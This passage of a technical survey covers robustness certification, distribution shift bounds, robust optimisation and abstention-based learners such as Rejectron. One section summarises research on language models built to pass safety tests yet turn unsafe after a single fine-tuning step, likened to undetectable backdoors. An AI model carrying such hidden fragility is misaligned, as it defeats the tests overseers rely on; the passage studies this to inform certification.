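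A false proof is particularly hard to notice. The organisers penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, and the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed every picture on which their attack succeeded. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining pictures, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. One benchmark tests for such errors by including counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, and the fourth-placed tool received eight penalties on it.

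Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so a network may behave differently from its mathematical description when two scores are nearly equal. The competition checks counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the results reproducible. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another version could give a different verdict in borderline cases. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

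## What is left of a guarantee when the data shift?

A certificate for one input stays valid wherever that input came from, because its proof uses only the model and the input. Certified accuracy and robust accuracy, however, are averages over inputs drawn from $P$, so both can fall when the inputs come from another distribution.

Suppose a classifier certifies its answers on 800 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, and 780 of those answers are correct. On 1,000 photographs taken in fog, it certifies 700 answers, and only 450 are correct. All 1,500 certificates are valid, but certified accuracy has fallen from 78% to 45%, and the share of certified answers that are wrong has risen from 2.5% to 36%.

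Randomised smoothing works the same way, even though its certificates hold only with 99.9% confidence. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise that the defender draws after receiving the input, so it does not depend on who chose the input.

Any statement about how often the answers are correct under $Q$ needs an assumption that connects $Q$ to $P$. The density-ratio bound assumes that no input is much more common under $Q$ than under $P$. Other guarantees use other measures of how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are.

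### A bound that compares the two sources

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that applies even if some correct labels differ between the two sources. For any rule $h$ in a class of yes-or-no rules,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

Two rules in the class may disagree at different rates under $P$ and under $Q$. The divergence $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates under $P$ and $Q$ that any single rule in the class achieves.

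The proof compares $h$ with that best joint rule, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong on an input from $Q$, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\frac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$. Under $P$, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{err}_P(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

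Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and gives it to a new user. If the filter's error rate is 1% on the old email, half the divergence is 4%, and the best joint rule errs on 1% of the old email and 1% of the new, then the filter errs on at most 7% of the new user's email.

The company can estimate the divergence without any labels from the new user by training a classifier to tell the two sources of email apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated divergence. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension 100 and 95% confidence, the theorem adds a sampling error of about 0.22 even with a million unlabelled inputs from each source. With 10,000 from each, the sampling error exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. Deep networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound would require even more data for them.

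No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate under $Q$. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, which is reasonable when people broadly agree on what counts as spam.

An attacker can push the divergence close to its maximum. Suppose $Q$ consists of a single input that $h$ gets wrong, repeated. A rich class will usually contain another rule that gives this input the opposite label from $h$ and agrees with $h$ on almost everything from $P$. The two rules then almost never disagree under $P$ but always disagree under $Q$, so half the divergence is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

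Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by converting inputs into an internal representation in which the two sources look alike. Wu, Winston and colleagues warn in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that reducing the first two terms of the bound this way can increase the third without limit. For example, the representation could make the sources indistinguishable by matching the new user's spam with the old users' legitimate mail, and the new user's legitimate mail with the old users' spam. No rule that uses this representation could then classify mail from both sources correctly.

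### Why the extra terms cannot be removed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no algorithm can avoid these terms by studying unlabelled inputs from $Q$ before choosing a rule. Assuming covariate shift, which means that each input keeps its correct label, does not guarantee success, even with the added assumption of a small divergence or a small $\lambda$.

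A version of one of their examples shows the first failure. Suppose $P$ produces the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999 and $Q$ produces the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, where the correct label is "no" for odd numbers and "yes" for even ones, and all labels are correct. The class contains threshold rules, which output "yes" below some number and "no" from there on. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 0.1%. A learner that has seen only "no" labels will presumably output "no" everywhere and be wrong on every input from $Q$.

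The bound still holds here, because $\lambda$, the total error of the best joint rule, is 99.9%. But $\lambda$ cannot be calculated from the learner's data, which would be exactly the same if the even numbers were also labelled "no" and $\lambda$ were zero. By the earlier two-labelling argument, the learner's expected error rate is at least 50% in one of the two cases.

The earlier example of the intervals $[3,5]$ and $[3,7]$, which fit the same training data, shows the second failure. If $Q$ produces only the number 6, the true interval makes no errors on either source, so $\lambda$ is zero, but the divergence is at its maximum.

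A popular remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that resemble inputs from $Q$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* presents pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using its data. Reweighting greatly improves the result on one task in each pair and badly harms it on the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the training distribution relates to $Q$, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from $Q$, which are often much easier to collect.

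Adaptation can still succeed where these theorems rule out a guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* notes that people, animals and machines clearly do adapt to new sources of data. It argues that few of the usual assumptions are both easy for an expert to judge in a particular case and strong enough to prove anything.

If $Q$ is fixed, labelled inputs from $Q$ remove the problem. With 1,000 of them chosen at random, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, at 95% confidence, that the error rate under $Q$ is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate, whatever $P$ is. A hospital can run this test when its patients change. The test helps little against an attacker, who can switch to a different $Q$ afterwards.

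### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst $Q$ within a set distance of $P$, so nobody has to know $Q$ in advance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure the distance by how far inputs have to move. Consider every way of moving the inputs from $P$ so that they end up distributed like $Q$. The Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ is the average movement in the cheapest of these. Training then aims at

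$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\rho$ is the budget. Unlike a bound on the density ratio, this allows $Q$ to contain inputs that $P$ never produces.

The budget limits average movement, so an attacker can divide it unevenly. With $\rho = 0.1$, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of inputs by 10 and leave the rest alone. Sinha and colleagues usually count squared distance instead, which lets the attacker move every input by 0.32 or 1% of inputs by 3.2.

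An attacker with a limit on the average distance inputs move is stronger than one with the same limit on each input. Suppose the nearest failure is 0.5 away for 4% of inputs and 2 away for the other 96%. If no input may move by more than 0.1, the attacker causes no failures. If 0.1 is the average, the attacker first moves the close 4%, which uses $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. The remaining 0.08 is enough to move another 4% of inputs by 2, so the error rate reaches 8%.

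Finding the worst $Q$ directly would mean searching over all distributions. Sinha and colleagues instead charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ per unit of movement. For any price, the worst expected loss within the budget is at most

$$\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(L(f_\theta(x'),y) - \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\big)\Big],$$

and the maximum inside can be computed for one input at a time. In the example, let a failure count as a loss of 1 and set $\gamma = 0.5$. Moving a close input costs 0.25 and leaves a gain of 0.75, while moving a distant one costs 1 and leaves nothing. The bound is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.04 \times 0.75 = 0.08$, exactly the error rate found above. A price of 1 also gives a valid bound, but a looser one of 0.12.

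With squared distance, a smooth loss and a high enough penalty for moving the input, the inner problem has a single peak, so a gradient search reliably finds the true maximum. The search in ordinary adversarial training may miss the worst input. But a high penalty corresponds to a small budget, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for larger budgets their method becomes a heuristic too. They also show that the inner maximum is NP-hard to compute for networks whose neurons have a sharp bend, so they use smooth neurons. Even then, in their experiment on handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training pictures.

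To cover all of $P$ rather than just a particular set of pictures, the bound needs an extra term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate.

### From single inputs to shifted distributions

Certificates for single inputs can also provide a guarantee for every $Q$ within a budget, because an attacker has to move an input beyond its certified radius to make the model fail. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. Assume that these figures hold for $P$ and that moved pictures keep their labels. Suppose the attacker can move pictures by 0.1 on average. In the worst case, the network fails on 18.3% of pictures without their being moved. The next 25.9% must each move at least 0.14, which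 uses 0.037 of the budget. The rest must each move at least 0.42, so the remaining budget is enough for at most another 15%. The network is therefore right on at least about 41% of pictures from any $Q$ within the budget. Above a budget of about 0.27, these certificates guarantee nothing.

The defender chooses the budget, but attacks and natural changes such as weather can exceed it. Brightening every CIFAR-10 picture by 10 grey levels moves each one by about 2.2 in pixel space, eight times the budget at which the guarantee runs out, although the pictures look almost the same. An attacker who repeatedly submits one failing picture has in effect moved every ordinary picture onto it, which is also a large shift in pixel space.

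A much larger budget would cover such shifts, but it would also cover changes that alter the correct label, as a large certified radius does. The average handwritten digit in Sinha and colleagues' data has a length of 9.21, so an attacker who may move 1% of digits by 10 can turn a typical digit into a black square.

### How robustness on P carries over in practice

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how data shifts affect the accuracy of defended image classifiers under attack. They tested 706 networks, of which 187 came from RobustBench or other published work, and trained the rest themselves. Eight of the 23 shifts were new collections of pictures, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the other 15 were kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. They tested each network on the shifted pictures with the kind of attack it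 had been trained to resist, and on ordinary pictures with six unfamiliar attacks, including larger perturbations and changes of colour or shape.

| Networks trained for | Average loss of robust accuracy on shifted pictures | Average loss under unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted pictures | Predicted ceiling under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per value | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
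| CIFAR-10, limit on total length | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, limit per value | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

For most data shifts, a network's robust accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts its robust accuracy on shifted ones, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation between networks. The ceilings in the table come from extending these lines to a network with perfect robustness on $P$. They apply only if future methods follow the same trend. The lines also have to be extended a long way, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the study had a robust accuracy of 70.7%.

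That network's robust accuracy fell to 44.4% on shifted pictures, while a much weaker network's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Li and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that gains on ordinary pictures bring diminishing returns under shift. But the stronger network kept a larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% against 58%. In this comparison, each extra point of robust accuracy on $P$ came with about 0.7 points on the shifted pictures.

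On ImageNet pictures with added fog, the rate was only about 0.1. The trend was also weaker for noise, contrast changes and artistic renderings of the objects, and most of the networks that departed from it were among the better ones. One defence lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, a drop that its ranking on ordinary pictures did not predict. For some unfamiliar attacks, robustness to the familiar attack did not predict robustness to the new one.

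A network that resists ordinary shifts can still fail under attack. The leading network on RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images was 83.5% accurate on shifted images without an attack and 0.5% accurate with one.

Li and colleagues also found a sign of robustness under shift that requires no labels. In the two shifts they checked, how often two networks agree on attacked pictures from $P$ closely predicts how often they agree on attacked pictures from $Q$. Earlier work had used the same pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy. The impossibility theorems imply that such a method cannot work for every shift, but it may work for many natural ones.

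Averaging results across shifts of different severity can hide sudden failures. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), which studied shifts without an attacker, reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of shift becomes slightly stronger. Large pre-trained models showed the same brittleness. A model's performance in light fog is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in slightly thicker fog.

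### When the model changes after the test

So far the model has stayed fixed while its inputs changed. But developers also update models after testing them. Because the error set $E$ depends on the model, an update can create failures that did not exist during the test.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no test based only on a language model's outputs can guarantee that the model will avoid a list of forbidden input-output pairs after an update, even if the tester can query every possible input. The update they consider is a single step of gradient descent on a set of training examples, and the result also holds when those examples are harmless.

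Different parameters can produce the same function but respond differently to training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two numbers, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, it outputs $x$. With $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$, it also outputs $x$, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both then take one gradient step on the input 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a loss that rises by one unit per unit of output. Each parameter moves in proportion to the other. In the first version, both become 0.99, and the model outputs about $0.98x$. In the second, $w_1$ hardly changes but $w_2$ falls to $-0.99$, and the model outputs about $-99x$.

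Large networks have many such hidden degrees of freedom. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can arrange them so that a single update makes the network produce chosen forbidden outputs, and that the number of these outputs can grow in proportion to a layer's width.

They also built deliberately fragile versions of two small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Before the update, an automated judge rated the fragile Llama's responses safe for 95% of one set of harmful requests. After one step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples, this fell to 8.5%, while the original Llama stayed at 97%. The fragile versions also began to give false answers to trivia questions and to reveal information they had previously withheld.

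The effect depended on the update. A step on mathematics problems left the fragile Llama's safety score at 92%, and with the smallest step size, Bakman and colleagues could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models, and they leave open how often milder forms occur. The fragile language models' outputs also did not exactly match those of the originals, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. The theorem covers models whose outputs do match exactly, but it proves only that such models exist.

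The result resembles the earlier one on undetectable backdoors, except that here the tested model may have no failing inputs. Even a worst-case guarantee covering every input to the current model would not cover the model after an update. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the updated model.

A guarantee can still hold after an update if the update rule preserves the property that the proof relies on. In Hu and colleagues' networks, for example, orthogonal matrices limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Any update that keeps the matrices orthogonal keeps that limit, although individual answers and their certified radii may change. For other models, the developer can repeat the tests after every update, which is practical for a release every few months but much harder for a model that keeps learning while people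 use it.

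## Does permission to abstain make a guarantee for arbitrary inputs possible?

The guarantees for shifted data so far assume that $Q$ stays close to $P$ in some sense, or that someone has labelled inputs from $Q$. Some such assumption is necessary if the model must answer every input, because two rules can agree on all the training data and disagree on the inputs an attacker submits. A model that may abstain can decline those inputs, and for some classes of rules this is enough to limit the number of wrong answers on any inputs, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

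A model that always abstains is never wrong, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstentions. It can't limit abstentions on the attacker's inputs, where abstaining may be the only safe response. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require few wrong answers on test inputs from any source, and few abstentions on inputs from the training distribution $P$. They assume that a single rule from a known class determines the correct labels in both training and use.

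### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

Suppose the correct label of a number between 0 and 1 is "no" below some threshold and "yes" from there on. Among 1,000 training examples, the largest "no" is 0.499 and the smallest "yes" is 0.501. The thresholds that fit these data give different labels only to numbers between 0.499 and 0.501. A learner that abstains there and answers everywhere else never makes an error, whatever an attacker submits. It also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. A new input from $P$ falls in the gap only if it would be the largest "no" or the smallest "yes" among all 1,001 inputs, which happens with probability at most 2 in 1,001.

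This strategy fails for intervals, where the label is "yes" only inside some unknown interval. If all 10,000 training examples are "no", the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, so every new input falls inside some interval that fits the data. A learner that abstains wherever the fitting rules disagree would therefore abstain on every new input. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this can happen even when $Q = P$. Answering "no" everywhere isn't safe either, because an attacker who knows the interval can submit one number from inside it 10,000 times.

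The learner can do better if it receives all the test inputs before it decides where to abstain. It counts the test inputs in each gap, abstains in any gap that contains more than 250, and answers "no" elsewhere. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 250 errors on 10,000 test inputs, or 2.5%. At most 39 gaps can contain more than 250 test inputs, so even if the attacker fills the 39 widest gaps, the learner abstains on only about 2.5% of ordinary inputs. Lowering the threshold from 250 to 100 would reduce the maximum error rate to 1% but raise abstentions to 5–6%.

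Each of the attacker's inputs looks normal by itself, and only their number in one place is suspicious. No method can detect this if it uses only the training data to decide where to abstain.

### The general algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension $d$. It receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

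1. Choose a rule $h$ from the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Among all rules that fit the training examples, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs, ignoring those on which the algorithm already abstains.
3. If $c$ and $h$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

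The attacker may choose the test inputs after seeing $h$, the training data and the algorithm, but the share of wrong answers still cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. The true rule also fits the training examples, so if $h$ gave wrong answers on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on all of those and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The limit on abstentions comes from the number of rounds. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. All the rules involved agree on the training examples, so the algorithm never abstains on one of those. If the region where it abstains had much weight under $P$, some of the $n$ training examples would almost certainly have fallen in it. This limits the region's weight to roughly $d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller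 $\varepsilon$ therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions, and the two limits are equal when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. More precisely, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong answers on the test inputs and the share of abstentions on ordinary inputs are both at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For $d = 100$, a million training examples, a million test inputs and 95% confidence, this is 6.5%. Reducing it to 1% takes over 50 million of each. Without a shift, the error rate of ordinary learning falls much faster, in proportion to $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, and that extra training examples cannot make up for a shortage of test inputs, or vice versa.

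Kalai and Kanade recover the faster rate by measuring performance differently. They charge 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed price $\alpha$ for an abstention. Their algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimise the highest total cost under any rule that fits the training data. Suppose an attacker replaces a share $q$ of the test inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost is then at most

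$$\alpha q + \frac{2d\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $q = 10\%$ and the same $d$ and $n$ as before, this is about 1.4%. The first term contributes 1%, which is also the loss a learner would have if it were given a list of the inputs the attacker had replaced and abstained on exactly those.

### The price of abstaining

None of these results limits how often the model abstains on the attacker's inputs. In the threshold example, someone who submits only numbers between 0.499 and 0.501 never gets an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate under $Q$ is at most the rate under $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is the smallest share of inputs that must be replaced to turn one distribution into the other. If the two distributions never produce the same input, the distance is 100% and the model may abstain on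 everything.

Abstaining works well against a spammer who needs the filter to give a wrong answer, but less well against someone who wants to disrupt a service or overload the people who review the inputs the model declines. It also causes problems when inputs shift naturally. For example, a hospital's model may give no answers for patients with a new disease, although a sudden cluster of abstentions could alert the doctors.

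The guarantee only partly protects ordinary users, because it limits the model's average abstention rate over $P$. If $\varepsilon^*$ is 1%, the guarantee allows the model to abstain on nearly every input from a group that supplies 0.5% of ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention rates may differ between groups in harmful ways.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

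The second step of Rejectron can take an enormous amount of computation because finding the best-fitting rule for arbitrary labels is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must with high probability have error at most $\varepsilon$ under $Q$. The learner must accept with high probability when $Q = P$, but may reject when $Q \neq P$. The only assumption relating $Q$ to $P$ is that they share a labelling rule.

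Their main test compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates. Suppose the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on inputs from $P$. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the test inputs have nearly the same moments as $P$, the two polynomials must also be close together under $Q$. A polynomial that fits the training labels well will then also fit the unseen labels under $Q$.

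This gives efficient algorithms for several standard classes, including decision trees and halfspaces (rules with a flat boundary), when the training inputs follow a normal distribution or are uniformly random bit strings. For halfspaces and normally distributed inputs with $D$ coordinates, the running time is $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$. The older approach of computing a divergence between $P$ and $Q$, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, takes exponential time with every known algorithm, even for halfspaces.

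Checking for shift can also be much harder than learning. Klivans and colleagues prove this for convex sets and for monotone functions of $D$ bits, whose output never changes from "yes" to "no" when a bit changes from 0 to 1. When there is no shift, known algorithms learn these classes in time of about $2^{\sqrt{D}}$, but any algorithm that meets the new definition needs time exponential in $D$. For $D = 100$, ignoring constants, learning takes $2^{10}$ steps without a shift and $2^{100}$ under the new definition.

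With a test based on moments, a single outlier could also make the learner reject every input. If a coordinate normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one input with a value of 1,000 in a test set of a million raises the average square of that coordinate from 1 to about 2. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by removing outliers first. If the average square of some polynomial is much higher on the test inputs than under $P$, almost all the test inputs on which that polynomial is very large must be outliers. The algorithm discards these and repeats the check. It can then accept a test set in which a fraction of roughly $\varepsilon$ of the inputs has shifted.

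Goldwasser and colleagues' original problem allows abstention on individual inputs. The same technique gave the first algorithms for this problem whose running time does not grow exponentially with $D$. For halfspaces, the running time is again $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$. These algorithms also require the training inputs to follow a normal or uniform distribution.

### Copying an expert in a new environment

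Each decision a robot or self-driving car makes affects which situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a learner that copies an expert. The learner receives records of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations from a new one. For a car, the records from the new environment could be dashcam videos from another city without the steering commands.

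The SeqRejectron algorithm follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the expert's recorded actions. It also keeps a few other policies that fit them equally well, called validators, and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. It rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, until it stops, it performs on average at most slightly worse than the expert does over the same period.

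A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. Suppose someone draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. On any route, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to depart from the learner's policy, so the chance that the challenger departs before all the validators is at most 1%. A result from game theory extends this from random challengers to every policy that fits the data, including the expert's own.

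SeqRejectron doesn't need more recorded journeys as journeys get longer, provided the total penalty for a journey stays bounded. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of recordings needed by the square of the journey's length, which is a million for 1,000 steps. But the learner must have recordings of the same expert in the new environment, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone altering that environment afterwards. The guarantee also excludes any penalty after the learner stops, which makes sense for a car only if it can always pull over safely.

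### Inputs that arrive one at a time

All of these methods collect many inputs from the new source before they answer. Some applications allow this. For example, a platform can check the day's images overnight. Other applications need an answer immediately, and a learner that must always answer can then do extremely badly.

Suppose the learner must label numbers between 0 and 1, where the correct label is "yes" for numbers at or above an unknown threshold and "no" for numbers below it. The learner receives the correct label after each answer. An attacker submits 0.5. If the learner answers "no", the correct label is "yes", so the threshold is at most 0.5 and the attacker submits 0.25 next. If the learner answers "yes", the correct label is "no", so the threshold is above 0.5 and the attacker submits 0.75 next. The attacker keeps submitting the midpoint of the range where the threshold could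 still be. The learner is wrong every time, yet some threshold always fits all the labels so far.

The attacker can choose the threshold before the game starts. An attacker who can predict the learner's answers can work out the whole sequence beforehand. If the learner guesses at random, the attacker can choose a threshold at random in advance, and the learner will still be wrong half the time.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1, the lowest of any class with more than one rule. For $T$ inputs from $P$, a learner that picks any threshold that fits the data so far makes only about $\log T$ errors. If an attacker chooses the inputs, the number of errors has no limit in theory, but the finite precision of real computers imposes one. With 64-bit inputs, a learner that takes a majority vote of the remaining thresholds makes at most about 64 errors. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the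 same argument gives a bound of 16 billion errors.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that abstention restores a useful limit. An attacker may insert any number of inputs into a stream from $P$, and the learner isn't told which ones. Wrong answers count as errors on every input, but abstentions count only on the ordinary inputs, those drawn from $P$. For thresholds, the learner again abstains between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes". It is never wrong, and in a stream of $T$ inputs it abstains on at most $2\log T$ ordinary ones, or about 28 when $T$ is one million.

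For intervals, this strategy again abstains far too often, so the learner has to risk some wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' general algorithm uses the probability $\rho_k$ that $k$ random inputs from $P$ could still have every possible combination of labels, given the data so far. It starts with $k$ equal to the VC dimension $d$. For each new input, it computes what $\rho_k$ would become if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that gives the higher value.

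If that answer is wrong, the other label was correct, so $\rho_k$ falls by more than 40%. Twenty-eight errors are enough to reduce it from 1 to below one in a million. Once $\rho_k$ is tiny, the algorithm continues with $k-1$. An ordinary input rarely leaves both values high, because then $k+1$ random inputs could still have every combination of labels fairly often, which the algorithm has already made unlikely. In total, the algorithm makes about $d^2\log T$ errors and abstains on at most $6d$ ordinary inputs on average. For $d = 10$ and a million inputs, that is roughly 1,400 errors and at most 60 such abstentions, no matter how many inputs the attacker inserts.

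This result assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that all labels are correct, including those of the attacker's inputs. The learner must also know $P$ exactly to compute $\rho_k$, and Goel and colleagues do not consider how long the computation takes. The algorithm does not need the correct label for an input on which it abstained, which matters in practice because often nobody would supply one.

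*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes the assumption that the learner knows $P$. Its algorithm works for every class of finite VC dimension, but the bounds are much weaker. At one setting, the bounds on the number of errors and the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs both grow as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million inputs, before constants and other factors.

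They also prove that some loss is unavoidable when the learner does not know $P$. For one class of VC dimension 1, an attacker can force any such learner into either 31 errors or 500 abstentions on average over a million inputs. If the learner knows $P$, Goel and colleagues' upper limits for such a class are about 14 errors and 6 abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard's general result also assumes that the attacker chooses all inputs in advance. For attackers who react to the learner's answers, they have a proof only for linear classifiers and some other structured classes. It is not known whether this proof extends to every class of finite VC dimension.

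### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 also abstained on suspicious inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection and correct classification are closely linked, although many researchers had expected detection to be easier. Suppose a detector is right on an ordinary input $x$, and either right or abstaining on every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Then one can build a classifier that never abstains and is right on every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

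The new classifier gives the detector's answer whenever there is one. If the detector abstains on an altered input $x'$, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for an input that the detector does answer, and gives that answer. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, so the detector's answer there is right. Similarly, a code for sending messages over noisy lines can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

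The search may take an impractical amount of computation, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255 per value would imply that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known one, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

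This check assumes that extra computation at inference time would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr acknowledges that this is a judgement based on current knowledge, which suggests that data are the main limit. Under the theorem, limits on data for classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs more examples also applies to detectors at twice the distance. Results about limited computation do not carry over, because the classifier constructed from the detector may be too slow to use.

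The reverse construction is more practical. It takes a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and turns it into a detector that answers only when every input within $\varepsilon/2$ would get the same answer. A certificate can show that this condition holds. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. If it answered only when it had a certificate of that radius, it would classify 55.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, and no change of length up to 0.84 to those pictures could produce a wrong answer. It would abstain on many of the others, including some that it now classifies correctly.

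Tramèr's theorem is consistent with Rejectron's guarantees. The theorem concerns a fixed detector that judges each input separately, and an ordinary input counts as a failure if the attacker can change it into even one input that gets a wrong answer. Rejectron limits the number of wrong answers on a particular set of test inputs. Every ordinary input may still have a nearby input that Rejectron's classifier gets wrong, and an attacker who learns where the classifier abstains can look for one. If the attacker then submits that input many times, Rejectron has to run again on the new inputs to restore its guarantee.

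### How far these algorithms are from large networks

The limits on errors and abstentions depend on the VC dimension, which is very large for large networks. If a network had a VC dimension of one million, which would be low for a modern one, reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to 1% would take about 800 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such formulas require, so Rejectron might perform better than its guarantee, but nobody has proved that it does.

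Rejectron also has to find the rule that fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ the most. With a neural network, a developer can only train a second network to disagree and hope that training finds the largest disagreement. If training misses it, the algorithm may stop too early, and its limit on errors no longer holds. Adversarial training also depends on a search that may miss the worst case.

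Real labels also rarely follow any rule in the class exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if we know only that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1% under both $P$ and $Q$, no algorithm can guarantee error and abstention rates that are both below about 3.5%.

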